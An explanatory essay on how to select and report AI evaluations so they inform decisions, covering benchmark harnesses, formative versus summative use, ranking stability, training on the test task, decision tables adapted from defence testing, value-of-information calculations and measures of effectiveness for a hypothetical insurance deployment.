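# How to select and report AI evaluations so that they inform decisions

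## What AI evaluations are and which decisions they serve

An AI evaluation is a planned test meant to answer a question about an AI system, such as whether it can solve school mathematics, find a tumour in a scan or help someone break into a computer network. Developers, academic groups, companies that buy AI and public bodies all run such tests or rely on results that others publish. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Aspen Digital's primer *Benchmarks 101* (2025) likens benchmarks to standardised exams, and the comparison applies to their drawbacks too. An exam is quick to run and lets people compare candidates, but it covers a narrow part of what candidates will later have to do, and teachers teach to it.

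People usually want an evaluation score to help them choose a model or decide whether to release one. A score that is good evidence for one of these decisions can be poor evidence for the other.

### One test, from task to score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, is a useful example because many later arguments are about it. It tests world knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions. A harness is the software, tools and settings that turn each question into text for a language model and determine what counts as the model's answer. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran MMLU with a public package called LM Evaluation Harness, using the settings of a leaderboard kept by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Each prompt contains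 five solved questions followed by a new question with its four options, and the model has to pick one. The metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Random guessing scores about 25%.

Besides MMLU, Hugging Face's leaderboard included GSM8K (mathematics problems that take several steps), ARC Challenge (grade-school questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). Someone who picked a model from the leaderboard used these tests as a suite, a set of evaluations that together serve one decision.

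Evaluation results can depend on the harness. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both test models on scoring software vulnerabilities and on attributing attacks to the groups behind them. The benchmarks rank the same ten models quite differently, and some models move by up to five places on vulnerability scoring. The benchmarks' software also differs in how it extracts an answer from the model's text, treats aliases and awards points. The comparison shows that these differences coincide with the disagreement in rankings, but not that they cause it. Still, a buyer who reads that one model beats another at vulnerability scoring should find out which harness produced that result.

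### Four decisions, and who pays for a mistake

People use AI evaluation scores to make at least four kinds of decision. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate*, a 2026 essay on what benchmarks are for, that these decisions differ in who bears the consequences when a score is misleading.

Developers use benchmarks to choose between training runs. They train several versions of a model on different mixtures of data, compare the scores and keep the mixture that scores best. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures this way. If a score is misleading, the team wastes a training cycle on a gain that isn't real. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that a data mixture that raises scores on one benchmark often lowers them on others in the same category of ability, so a team that tracks only one commonsense test may choose a mixture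 that makes its model do worse on other commonsense tests.

A buyer uses AI evaluations to choose a model for a product. A poor choice hurts the buyer and its customers, but the buyer can run a pilot, watch how the model does, and switch. It has reason to do so because the mix of questions in a test can change which model it would select. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a simulation that showed this by assembling thousand-question tests a hundred times under four different sampling rules.

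A laboratory deciding on release is in a different position, because much of the cost of a wrong "yes" falls on users, and on third parties whom those users can harm. None of them had any part in the test. (A wrong "no" falls mostly on the laboratory, which gives it a motive to read an ambiguous result generously.)

Of the decisions that evaluations inform, the hardest is a regulator's decision whether to allow access to a system. If the regulator approves a system that is not ready, the public bears the harm. It cannot easily try the system first, as a product team can. Koyejo notes that many of its tools, such as audits, recalls and liability, work only after release, so it has to rely on evidence that developers supply in advance. Developers will also optimise for whatever threshold the rule sets.

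### Formative and summative evaluation

Evaluation theorists named this difference in the 1960s. Lee Cronbach argued that evaluation does more for education when it improves a course still in development than when it appraises a finished one. Michael Scriven replied in 1967 that both uses matter, and he called them formative and summative evaluation. Formative evaluation helps improve something during its development, while summative evaluation judges it for someone who needs a verdict. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat Robert Stake's illustration that the cook tasting the soup is doing formative evaluation and the guests tasting it are doing summative evaluation. They stress that no test is formative or summative in itself, because the distinction depends on the purpose for which its results are interpreted.

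Koyejo applies this distinction to AI. A benchmark can work as a compass, showing a research team whether it is moving in the right direction, without certifying that a system is ready for use. He thinks much of the disagreement over whether benchmarks are "broken" comes from people having different uses in mind. As evidence, he cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) with practitioners who had used benchmarks or decided against them. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. Academics found public benchmarks adequate for tracking research, while people in product and policy work often judged the same benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions.

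Koyejo distinguishes the uses of an evaluation score by who acts on it (the team building the system or someone outside it) and whether they read it as a ranking or as an absolute level.

| | Read as a ranking | Read as a level |
|---|---|---|
| **The builder acts** | "Is the new version better?" (a choice between training runs) | An internal pass mark (a laboratory's release decision) |
| **An outsider acts** | A ranking that serves as a verdict (a buyer's choice of model) | "Is this safe to allow?" (a regulator's decision on access) |

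Formative uses tend to fall at the top left of the grid and summative ones at the bottom right, but Koyejo stresses that purpose sets the standard of evidence and that position is only a rough guide to purpose. A release decision is summative even though the builder makes it. A buyer may be in either cell of the bottom row. A company that will certainly buy one of five models needs only a ranking, but a ranking can't show whether any of the five is good enough.

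Koyejo warns that people can apply a score produced for one use to another without supplying the extra evidence that the new use needs. For example, a developer may cite an internal MMLU comparison in a press release, and readers may then take it as a reason to believe that the model is fit for a hospital.

Koyejo and Scriven seem to disagree about how rigorous formative evaluation must be. Koyejo holds that formative work can rely on a rough signal, even a partly gamed one (gaming means raising a score without raising the quality it stands for), because the harm from mistakes is limited and falls on those who took the risk. Scriven considered it a fallacy that formative evaluation can be more informal, since sloppy midcourse corrections send a project the wrong way. They are probably worried about different errors. If a developer compares two training runs and both scores are ten points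 too high, the comparison is unaffected because the shared error cancels out. But an error that favours one run can make the worse run look better, and Scriven's strictness seems right for errors of that kind.

### Rankings can hold when levels do not

The best evidence that shared errors cancel comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a benchmark of labeled photographs, and its usual metric, top-1 accuracy, is the share of photographs for which a model's first guess matches the label. Researchers had been tuning models against the same public test images for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new version of the test from scratch for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They gathered photographs from the original source, Flickr, and from a similar period. At least ten paid crowd workers viewed each image and marked whether it showed a given class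 of object. The team then selected 10,000 images on which workers agreed about as often as they did on the originals.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss that the paper equates with about five years of progress in the field. The order of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152 was 21st on both tests, and AlexNet, an early neural network, was 64th on both.

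Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts. Let L(S) be the error rate on the old test and L(S′) the rate on the new one, and let L(D) and L(D′) be the rates that the model would have on the unlimited pools of images behind each test. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′)).

The term L(D′) − L(S′) is chance variation from drawing the new sample, which with 10,000 images is about one point either way. L(S) − L(D) is the adaptivity gap, the inflation in scores from years of tuning on one test. Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if this gap were large and growing. On average, new accuracy was 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.11 points on the new one. That leaves L(D)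 − L(D′), a difference in difficulty between the two pools, as the leading explanation for the drop.

The team also built two more test sets from the same candidate photographs, one from images that at least 70% of workers had selected and one from the images that workers selected most often. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set for the first and 2.1 points higher for the second, compared with 11.8 points lower for the main new test set. All three sets had correct labels. A defensible choice about which photographs to include therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and its close equivalents. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to write "at least 80% on ImageNet" into a contract.

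Koyejo describes this result as "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". The experiment cannot exclude a kind of overfitting that changes every model's score by the same amount. The order of more than sixty models was stable overall, but this doesn't settle which of the top models to choose. The model that led on the old test came third on the new one, the model that had been fourth came first, and both scored 72.2%. Even so, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) also conclude in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that ImageNet scores support claims about rankings much better than claims about error rates, partly because models that do well on ImageNet tend to do well on other image benchmarks.

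### Training for the test distorts rankings too

One likely reason for ImageNet's stable order is that its competitors mostly learned from the same training images. Language model developers, however, each choose their own data, often in secret, and some choose data that resembles the tests. Qwen's developers, for instance, included examples of instructions and answers in the first stage of training, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task and do not regard it as cheating. It differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves leak into the training data.

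To see how much this matters, the researchers tested 56 open models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is a model's accuracy, C the computing power used for its initial training, c the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, r the score from guessing and ε noise. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones trained with equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before each test: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on each, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

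Rankings of model families changed in the same way. As released, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. After equal preparation, none of the three families did better than the others at a given amount of computing power.

The newer models seem to have learned mostly how to answer multiple-choice questions. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model is not shown a list of options and the harness takes the answer that the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, but they led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions when the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does. Putting MMLU into the cloze format nearly eliminated the newer models' 7-point lead on it. If the newer models had memorised the answers, their lead would not have depended on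 the format in this way. A seemingly minor choice in the harness therefore determined whether newer models ranked above older ones.

These are fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, but the pattern has appeared again since. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) examines models that various groups had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve their reasoning. Their average advantage over the original was 27%, but most of it disappeared once the original had similar preparation. Some gains from imitating a stronger model appeared to last.

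*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when they do so for only half the pairs. The average was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means that someone choosing between two models would see two benchmarks rank them in opposite orders about a quarter of the time. The average was only slightly higher among mathematics benchmarks, at 0.55. When every model was given the same training for a benchmark before being tested on it, the overall average rose to 0.76, which corresponds to opposite orders about one time in eight.

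Better agreement does not necessarily mean that the results are right. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares tests written in a language with translations of MMLU into that language. It finds values of τ close to 0.9 on several tests, but warns that strong models do well on most things, so high agreement may reflect little more than general strength. The same caution applies to the 0.76, because a single factor accounts for 86% of the variation in scores after equal preparation.

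Which ranking is useful to a buyer depends on whether it plans to fine-tune the model. A company that will fine-tune on its own data should compare candidates after equal preparation, though it may not have the access to do this with closed models. A company that will use the model as it comes should look at the unadjusted score, because good preparation is part of what it is paying for. That preparation must still suit the company's own tasks. A lead on MMLU that comes from skill with multiple-choice questions is worth little to a company whose customers don't ask multiple-choice questions. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that models typically move six or seven places between their ranking on a commonsense benchmark and their ranking on practical tasks.

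## Starting from the decision

Decision-makers, the people or bodies that will act on an evaluation's result, waste less testing if they first write down the decision, then a question whose answer would change it, and only then look for a test. People often work in the opposite order, choosing an AI evaluation because it is well known or easy to run and asking only afterwards what the score means for their decision.

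### From a decision to a test

Suppose an insurance company is considering an AI model to draft replies to customers' questions about claims. It should first establish who will decide, what the options are and when the decision is due. If the head of customer service will sign the contract, the tests have to measure what she needs to know, rather than what interests the engineers who run them. Her options might be Model A, Model B and carrying on without AI. The last is easy to forget, but while it is open she needs more than a ranking of A and B. A result that arrives after she signs can't affect her choice, so if she has to sign by 1 March, a four-week pilot must start in January.

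The next step is to write a question whose answer she can act on. "Does Model A save staff at least two minutes per reply, counting the time they spend correcting its draft?" is better than "How good is Model A?" One way to check a question is to ask her what she would do given each possible answer. If she would sign the contract whatever the answer, the company has the wrong question or she has already made up her mind.

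Before anyone runs the test, she should say which results would lead to which action. People who have already seen a score can usually find a reason to accept it. If the pilot saves 90 seconds per reply, a team that has worked on the project for months may well call this promising, even though nobody would have agreed beforehand to buy a model that saved so little time. Setting the rule early also brings out disagreements before the pilot starts, for example if the finance director won't pay for a saving of less than three minutes.

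A rule fixed in advance can turn out to be bad. For example, the pilot might save no staff time but get replies to customers a day sooner, a benefit nobody considered when setting the rule. The head of customer service can still buy the model, but she should record why she departed from the rule so that others can judge whether she learned something from the pilot or is making an excuse.

Finally, the company should drop any test if no plausible result would change its decision. If it will pilot both models whatever their MMLU scores, and then choose between them based on the pilot, it has no reason to compare the scores. It may still have to run such a test because of a legal duty or a customer's request, but it shouldn't count the result as evidence for this decision.

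### The Integrated Decision Support Key

American defence testers have a standard tool for this kind of planning, the Integrated Decision Support Key. It is a table, or a set of linked tables, that links each decision in a weapons programme to the questions, measures and test events that inform it. Beers (2024), in *Decision-Supporting Capability Evaluation throughout the Capability Development Lifecycle*, dates the key to 2020. Testers first define the decision, then the capabilities they must evaluate to inform it, and lastly the events that will supply the data. Beers considers defining the decisions the hardest part, and suggests asking what decision someone needs to make, when they need to make it, and what information is essential to it.

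The US Department of Defense manual *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires a programme's test strategy to include a key. For each decision, the key lists the criteria the system must meet before the programme can proceed, and the live data and simulation results testers need to evaluate it. An interim decision needs only a preliminary finding on whether the system works in use, while a decision to field the system or start full-rate production needs a firm determination. The key also covers updates after fielding, so evaluation continues after the purchase.

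*Model-Based Integrated Decision Support Key* (Anyanhun and Arndt, 2024) describes what testers can record about each decision, including the question, the outcome, the data and its source, the date, and the level of confidence required. The required confidence is well worth recording because it affects how many replies testers have to read. A buyer who would accept a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about staff time may want a much lower chance of being wrong about whether a model makes false promises to customers.

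The Department of Defense's manual also requires programmes overseen by its operational test office to submit their final test strategy at least 30 days before the decision it informs, unless the parties agree otherwise. Operational testing can't begin until the office has approved the strategy and its projected funding. Under the manual, contracts must give government testers access to the contractor's test plans, data and reports and, for AI components, to documentation of the training data and the results of algorithm evaluations. A company buying AI can ask a vendor for similar access, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

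Government testers don't repeat every test a contractor has run. The manual requires an assessment of how much independent testing each decision needs and how much data testers can take from earlier tests. The assessment depends partly on how closely the earlier test environment resembled real operations and how much harm a failure could do. The same considerations can help an AI buyer decide how much to rely on a vendor's scores.

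These plans often go out of date. Arndt, Crawford and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Based Test and Evaluation Master Plan Technical Introduction* that current keys are sets of Excel spreadsheets, and that test plans can become "shelfware" once officials have approved them. They think much of a plan's value comes from the planning itself, because it makes the parties agree on what to test. To keep plans current, they propose linking the tables to digital models of the weapon system. An insurance company hardly needs this, but somebody should update its table when a vendor changes a model or a price. The worked examples from Beers and from Anyanhun and Arndt show how to build a key, but they are hypothetical, so there is little evidence here on whether keys improve decisions.

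### A decision table for buying a model

The insurance company could adapt the key as follows. The thresholds are invented, and a real company would have to work them out from its own costs.

| Decision, owner and date | Question | Test | Action fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models to pilot; project manager; 10 January | Which of six candidates are too weak to try? | Run all six on 1,000 past customer questions in the same harness | Pilot the two cheapest models that answer at least 80% correctly |
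| Buy A, B or neither; head of customer service; 1 March | How much staff time does each model save per reply, after corrections? | Four-week pilot that assigns questions at random to A, B or staff alone | Buy the model that saves more, if the 90% confidence interval for its saving lies wholly above two minutes; otherwise buy neither |
| Whether to send routine replies without a staff check; chief risk officer; 1 June | Does the model ever promise a payment that the policy excludes? | Staff check every reply for three months, and testers spend a week trying to provoke false promises | Keep checking every reply if either group finds a false promise worth over $1,000 |
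| Whether to accept a new version; head of customer service; at each update | Is the new version worse at this job? | Repeat the 1,000 questions and the prompts that caused earlier failures | Stay on the old version if accuracy falls by more than three points or an old failure returns |

The first test uses the company's own questions because the decision is about its own work. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, similarly built an internal benchmark from tasks such as finding prospective customers and summarising service cases (Fortune, 2025).

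The decision about unchecked replies needs a different kind of test from the decision about staff time. The company can use an average to estimate how much time it will save, but an average would hide a few false promises that could cost more than the model saves. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately for systems that use machine learning. In traditional test designs, testers try a system under selected conditions and assume that its behaviour changes smoothly between them. A small change in input can change a machine-learning model's output sharply, so these designs tend to make the system look more predictable than it is. The guidebook therefore recommends red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for failures and use each result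 to choose the next attempt. It gives less guidance on testing a model that writes letters, since it describes the testing of generative AI as still "in its infancy".

A developer deciding whether to release a model could draw up the same kind of table, with full release, release to selected customers and delay as the options. Worst-case tests would matter more for this decision, because much of the harm from a bad release falls on outsiders. Some laboratories publish safety thresholds that tie test results to actions in this way.

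### What a test is worth

The general rule is to compare a test's cost with its value of information, which is how much the test improves the expected outcome of the decision before subtracting that cost. A test that can't change the decision has zero value of information, which is why it can be dropped.

Suppose that deploying a good system gains $10 million, deploying a bad one loses $20 million, and not deploying gives nothing. The company thinks the chance that its system is good is 0.7. In millions of dollars, deploying it untested is worth

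0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

The break-even chance p is the chance of a good system at which deploying is worth exactly as much as not deploying:

10p − 20(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 2/3.

The company is only just above this level, so a modest piece of bad news should change its mind. Consider a test that 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones pass. The chance that the system is good and passes is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the chance that it is bad and passes is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A pass therefore raises the chance that it is good to 0.63/0.69, or 0.91, while a failure lowers it to 0.07/0.31, or 0.23. The company should deploy after a pass and not after a failure, which is worth

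0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 5.1.

That is $4.1 million more than deploying without testing, so the company should pay at most that much for the test, including the cost of any delay. A perfect test would add $6 million, the most any test could be worth for this decision.

The value falls if developers learn to get bad systems through the test.

| Bad systems that pass | Chance of a good system after a pass | Chance after a failure | Value of the best policy ($ million) | Added by the test ($ million) |
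|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.23 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0 |

At 90%, good and bad systems pass equally often, so the result contains no information. The test stops being useful slightly earlier, at about 88%, because the company should then deploy even a system that fails, as it is still likely enough to be good. A company that doesn't notice the change and keeps rejecting every system that fails does worse than if it had never tested. At 90%, its policy is worth 0.9, compared with 1 for deploying without testing.

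Even a test that nobody games is worthless if neither result would change the decision. With the original test, which only 20% of bad systems pass, a company that starts out 95% sure that its system is good will still be 70% sure after a failure. That is above break-even, so it will deploy whatever the result. A company that starts out 20% sure will be only 53% sure after a pass, which is below break-even, so it won't deploy either way. The test can change the decision only if the company starts out between about 31% and 94% sure, and it is worth most when the company starts at break-even.

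A test's value also depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a bad system would also harm the public, raising the total loss from 20 to 200. The break-even chance is then 200/210, or 0.95, but a pass on the original test raises the chance of a good system only to 0.91. A regulator who counts the whole loss should therefore refuse permission even after a pass, so the test is worth nothing to the regulator, though it was worth 4.1 to the company. The test would be useful to the regulator only if it passed no more than about one in ten bad systems. A developer and a regulator can thus agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a test is good enough.

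This calculation uses pass rates, which people rarely know. Estimating them requires a record of how systems performed in use after passing or failing the test. But the break-even chance needs only the gains and losses, and rough guesses at the other numbers are often enough to show that a test isn't worth its cost. It makes sense to repeat the calculation with different guesses. The Department of Defense's guidebook cites a similar rule, which requires teams comparing possible weapons programmes to check how much their results depend on key assumptions.

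### Whether benchmarks suffice for users' decisions

The best evidence on how people use benchmarks in decisions comes from *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in product, eight in research and three in policy, and they included a nurse, a venture capitalist and a chief technology officer.

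Interviewees used benchmark scores to reject models more often than to choose them. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A software developer said that people made small code changes because of benchmarks, but that he had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of one. His experience may not have been typical. When the researchers sorted interview passages by topic, they marked ten in which a benchmark had directly settled a decision, 14 in which it had influenced one and two in which it had made no difference.

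Using benchmarks mainly to reject models can be reasonable. Suppose the company with the 0.7 chance of a good system uses an easy test that 99% of good systems and 60% of bad ones pass. A pass raises the chance only to 0.79, but a failure lowers it to about 0.06. The test adds 2.3 even though most bad systems pass it. An easy benchmark can therefore be a good first screen, as in the insurance company's January decision, and still be useless for certifying that a system is good.

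Most of the complaints were about how much the test differed from the job. A researcher in medical AI said that results on multiple-choice questions did not carry over well to the clinic. An AI engineer described a legal benchmark on which models score 70 to 80%, and asked whether a firm should rely on the models now or wait until they reach 95 or 99%. He added that if people score 60% on the same questions, the models are doing very well. The firm can't decide from the score alone, because it also needs a human baseline and an idea of how many errors it can tolerate. People who worked on speech recognition were happier with their benchmarks, because their usual metric, word error rate, is close to what they want from the product.

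Many interviewees were building benchmarks for their own uses. Others, including the chief technology officer, had given up on automated scores. The officer's company inspected its models' results by hand because the differences that mattered were too subtle for automated scores to detect. All three groups wanted human evaluation alongside benchmarks, but many interviewees said it was expensive.

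Hardy and colleagues' study is better evidence of why people distrust a benchmark than of how many do. They recruited some of their interviewees through personal contacts and referrals. Most of the interviewees were men, and few had decided against using benchmarks. Models have also improved a great deal since September 2024.

### Ngo's criteria for safety evaluations

Choosing a test is harder when its purpose is to find dangerous capabilities. One reason is that the field has yet to agree on what a good evaluation is, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed four criteria and wrote, as a worry rather than a firm conclusion, that he often saw ideas for safety evaluations that failed all of them.

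1. Testers should be able to measure the thing rigorously. Ngo thinks that some abilities are easy to study in a laboratory, but that a model's economic or scientific impact depends on so much else that tests of the model alone will often predict it badly. He also wants evaluations to be simple, because each arbitrary choice in the design gives testers another way to get the result they prefer.
2. The evaluation should be informative across a wide range of ability. A test that a model simply passes or fails, such as the Turing test, is useful only around the time when models begin to pass it. A test that registers large improvements on the way there lets people extrapolate.
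3. The capability should be clearly worrying. Many people are concerned about hacking and deception, whereas Ngo thought that automated AI research worried only people who already believed that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. The result should motivate a useful response. If nobody knows what action an evaluation should lead to, Ngo thinks it is often more valuable to work out the action than to build the evaluation.

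The demand for a useful response is very close to the rule that the decision-maker should fix the action in advance. The demand for information across a wide range is compatible with that rule, even though a fixed action needs a cut-off. Testers can measure on a continuous scale, and the decision-maker can mark the point at which she will act. She then has some warning as models approach it.

Rigour and relevance are harder to reconcile. A regulator may want to know whether releasing a model will lead to more break-ins to computer networks, but testers are better able to measure whether the model can exploit known flaws in a test network. Starting from the decision makes this gap easier to see but does not close it. It seems best to measure this narrower ability well and then state the judgement that connects the score to the regulator's question, so that people can dispute that judgement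 separately.

Whether a capability is "clearly worrying" depends on who has to act. A result about automated AI research may not worry the public, but it could change the decision of a laboratory's release committee that already takes the risk seriously. Public opinion could change too, if automated research stops sounding like science fiction.

Ngo expected model releases, demonstrations and "warning shots" (alarming incidents that fall short of catastrophe) to drive action more than evaluations do. He concluded that anyone who builds an evaluation should be able to explain how it will matter, either by producing insight or by persuading people. He advised against trying to do both at once.

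### Testing before a decision is in view

This may seem too strict, because people have learned a lot from tests they ran with no decision in mind. Researchers told Hardy and colleagues that a public data set attracts technical people to a problem, and that benchmarks were a large part of why their field had progressed. The people who built the early benchmarks could not have listed the decisions that later depended on them. People also cannot write a question about an ability that nobody expects. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of ChatGPT, whose ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. The guidebook suggests that testers of such models may need to find out what else a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does its intended task.

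The calculation above leaves out this kind of benefit because it includes only options and outcomes that have already been identified. An exploratory test may reveal an option nobody had considered or a kind of failure the calculation omitted.

Beers applies the decision table to early research too, where the decisions are smaller and more immediate, such as which technology to fund next or whether a laboratory result is ready for a prototype. The data can come from events that people hold for other reasons. Military commanders run exercises to train their forces, but an exercise can often also supply data on new equipment if the developers say beforehand what they need. Similarly, an insurance company whose staff are already trying out a new model could ask them to record its mistakes.

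This answer works for a lot of exploratory testing, but people can overuse it, since almost any test might inform some future research decision. A practical compromise is to give exploration a fixed budget and a date for deciding whether to continue, without requiring a justification for each test.

If an exploratory result could later affect a decision to buy or release a model, testers should check it with new data. Suppose the insurance company tries Model B on 20 kinds of customer question and finds that it does remarkably well on one of them. Part of that success is probably luck, because the company had 20 chances to find such a result. It should try the model on new questions of the same kind before using the result to decide which model to buy.

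## Choosing measures of effectiveness as well as performance

The insurance company planned to test six models on past customer questions and then measure how much staff time two of them saved. The share of questions a model answers correctly is a measure of performance, which describes what a system or unit does. The time saved is a measure of effectiveness, which describes whether using the system achieves its purpose. Developers can publish measures of performance without knowing anything about a buyer's business, so buyers see a lot of them. Buyers who want to know about effectiveness usually have to collect the evidence themselves.

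### The two measures in military doctrine

Military planners need this distinction because a unit can carry out every task it receives and still get no closer to its objective. The five American services share a manual, *Operation Assessment* (2026), from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), which writes procedures for all of them. The manual's April 2026 revision adds an appendix on the two kinds of measure.

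The manual defines an indicator as a specific piece of information from which people can infer the state of something. A measure of performance is an indicator of how well someone carries out an action, and people use it to answer the question "Are we doing things right?" To answer "Are we doing the right things?", they use a measure of effectiveness, which is an indicator of change in the state of a system, found by comparing observations over time. For example, the gallons of diesel that a unit supplies to local security forces each month measure its performance, while the number of tips to a hotline can measure effectiveness.

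ALSSA gives three reasons why a completed task doesn't show that an operation worked. The task may have been the wrong one, the unit may have done it badly, or the enemy may have countered it. The insurance company could have the same three problems. Its model might write excellent replies to questions that customers could have answered by reading the website, it might write poor replies, or dishonest claimants might learn which wording gets a favourable answer.

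An older handbook, Joint Staff J-7's *Commander's Handbook for Assessment Planning and Execution* (2011), also classes the amount of effort under measures of performance. So if a company reports that many of its staff have used an AI tool, this shows that they are making an effort with the tool, but not that they are benefiting from it.

A measure of effectiveness needs a baseline because it tracks change. The insurance company should record how long replies take before the pilot or keep some staff working without AI during it, as its plan already requires.

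ALSSA describes measures of performance as typically simple to choose and measures of effectiveness as typically challenging. One of the manual's examples illustrates the difficulty. The desired effect is to reduce enemy air forces near a capital to below 30% of their strength, but the proposed measures of effectiveness include contacts with platoon-sized or larger forces, which seem to be poor evidence about aircraft. People can also mistake a number for a measure of effectiveness and be misled for years, as they were by body counts in Vietnam.

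### Working back from the outcome

The manual describes a way to get from a vague goal to something observable. A planner writes down the outcome and asks whether it is specific enough to guide people's work. If it isn't, she breaks it into narrower outcomes and asks again. For each outcome that is specific enough, she lists the questions she would have to answer to know whether the unit is achieving it. She then asks whether she could answer each question by observation. If so, the evidence that would answer it is an indicator. If not, she replaces the question with narrower ones.

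In ALSSA's example, a headquarters wants to help a partner country build professional, self-sustaining security institutions. The planners break this goal into five objectives, including that security forces are "properly trained". That objective is also unclear, so they break it down twice more to reach something they can ask a factual question about.

The manual warns against listing indicators without first working through the questions. The resulting list is too long and hard to prioritise, and it is unclear how the items relate to each other. A company that starts with every benchmark it can find is likely to have the same trouble. The manual also requires that indicators be relevant, collectable at a reasonable cost and quick enough to change during the operation, and that someone have the resources to collect them.

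"Serve customers better" is too vague to guide the insurance company's staff. A narrower goal might be for customers to get a correct answer about their claim without asking twice, and for staff to spend less time answering. The company can then check its records to see whether customers write again about the same claim. Working back from that measure to the model gives a chain of four steps.

| Step | What the company measures | What can still go wrong afterwards |
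|---|---|---|
| Test score | Share of 1,000 past questions that the model answers correctly | Live questions refer to documents that the test left out |
| Task done | Share of live questions for which the model writes a complete, correct draft | Staff distrust the drafts and write their own |
| Work accepted | Share of drafts that staff send without rewriting | Checking takes too long, or busy staff approve mistakes |
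| Outcome improved | Staff minutes per reply, and share of customers who write again within 14 days | Customers give up, or phone instead |

The top three rows contain measures of performance and the last contains measures of effectiveness. A simple calculation shows why a lead in the first row may not survive to the last. Let T be the minutes a staff member needs to write a reply unaided, r the minutes she needs to check a draft, and a the share of drafts she accepts. If she starts again from nothing whenever she rejects a draft, her average time with the model is r + (1 − a)T, so the model saves

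T − r − (1 − a)T = aT − r.

Suppose unaided replies take six minutes. Model A answers 90% of the past questions correctly, and staff accept 60% of its drafts, but the drafts are long and take two minutes to check. It saves 0.6 × 6 − 2 = 1.6 minutes per reply. Model B answers only 85% correctly and staff accept 55% of its drafts, but they can check one in a minute. It saves 0.55 × 6 − 1 = 2.3 minutes. Model B clears the company's two-minute threshold and Model A doesn't, although Model A has the better test score and the better acceptance rate. (These numbers are invented, but the company could get real ones from a few days of timing.)

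### Validity as a test of the links

Moving from one row of the table to the next requires an assumption, and measurement theory names two of the ways to check it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For the insurance company, this means whether the 1,000 questions test the ability to answer customers. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts results in actual use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes construct validity as a foundational idea that AI evaluators have given limited attention. It also cites an empirical finding by Meimandi and colleagues that evaluations of AI agents fail to support the productivity claims based on them. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Salaudeen, Reuel, Koyejo and colleagues, proposes a framework for AI evaluation centred on validity.

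Construct validity may be weak partly because people rarely write down what they mean to measure. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) separate four levels: a background concept, a systematised concept, measurement instruments and individual measurements. They think AI researchers tend to jump from the background concept to the instrument.

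For the insurance company, the background concept could be "a good reply". The systematised version might be a reply that states what the policy covers, tells the customer what to do next and promises nothing the policy excludes. The instrument is the set of questions with its marking guide, and the measurements are the marks. Writing out the systematised version lets a claims manager object, before anyone marks a thousand replies, that it leaves out tone. It also separates disagreements about the definition from disagreements about the marking.

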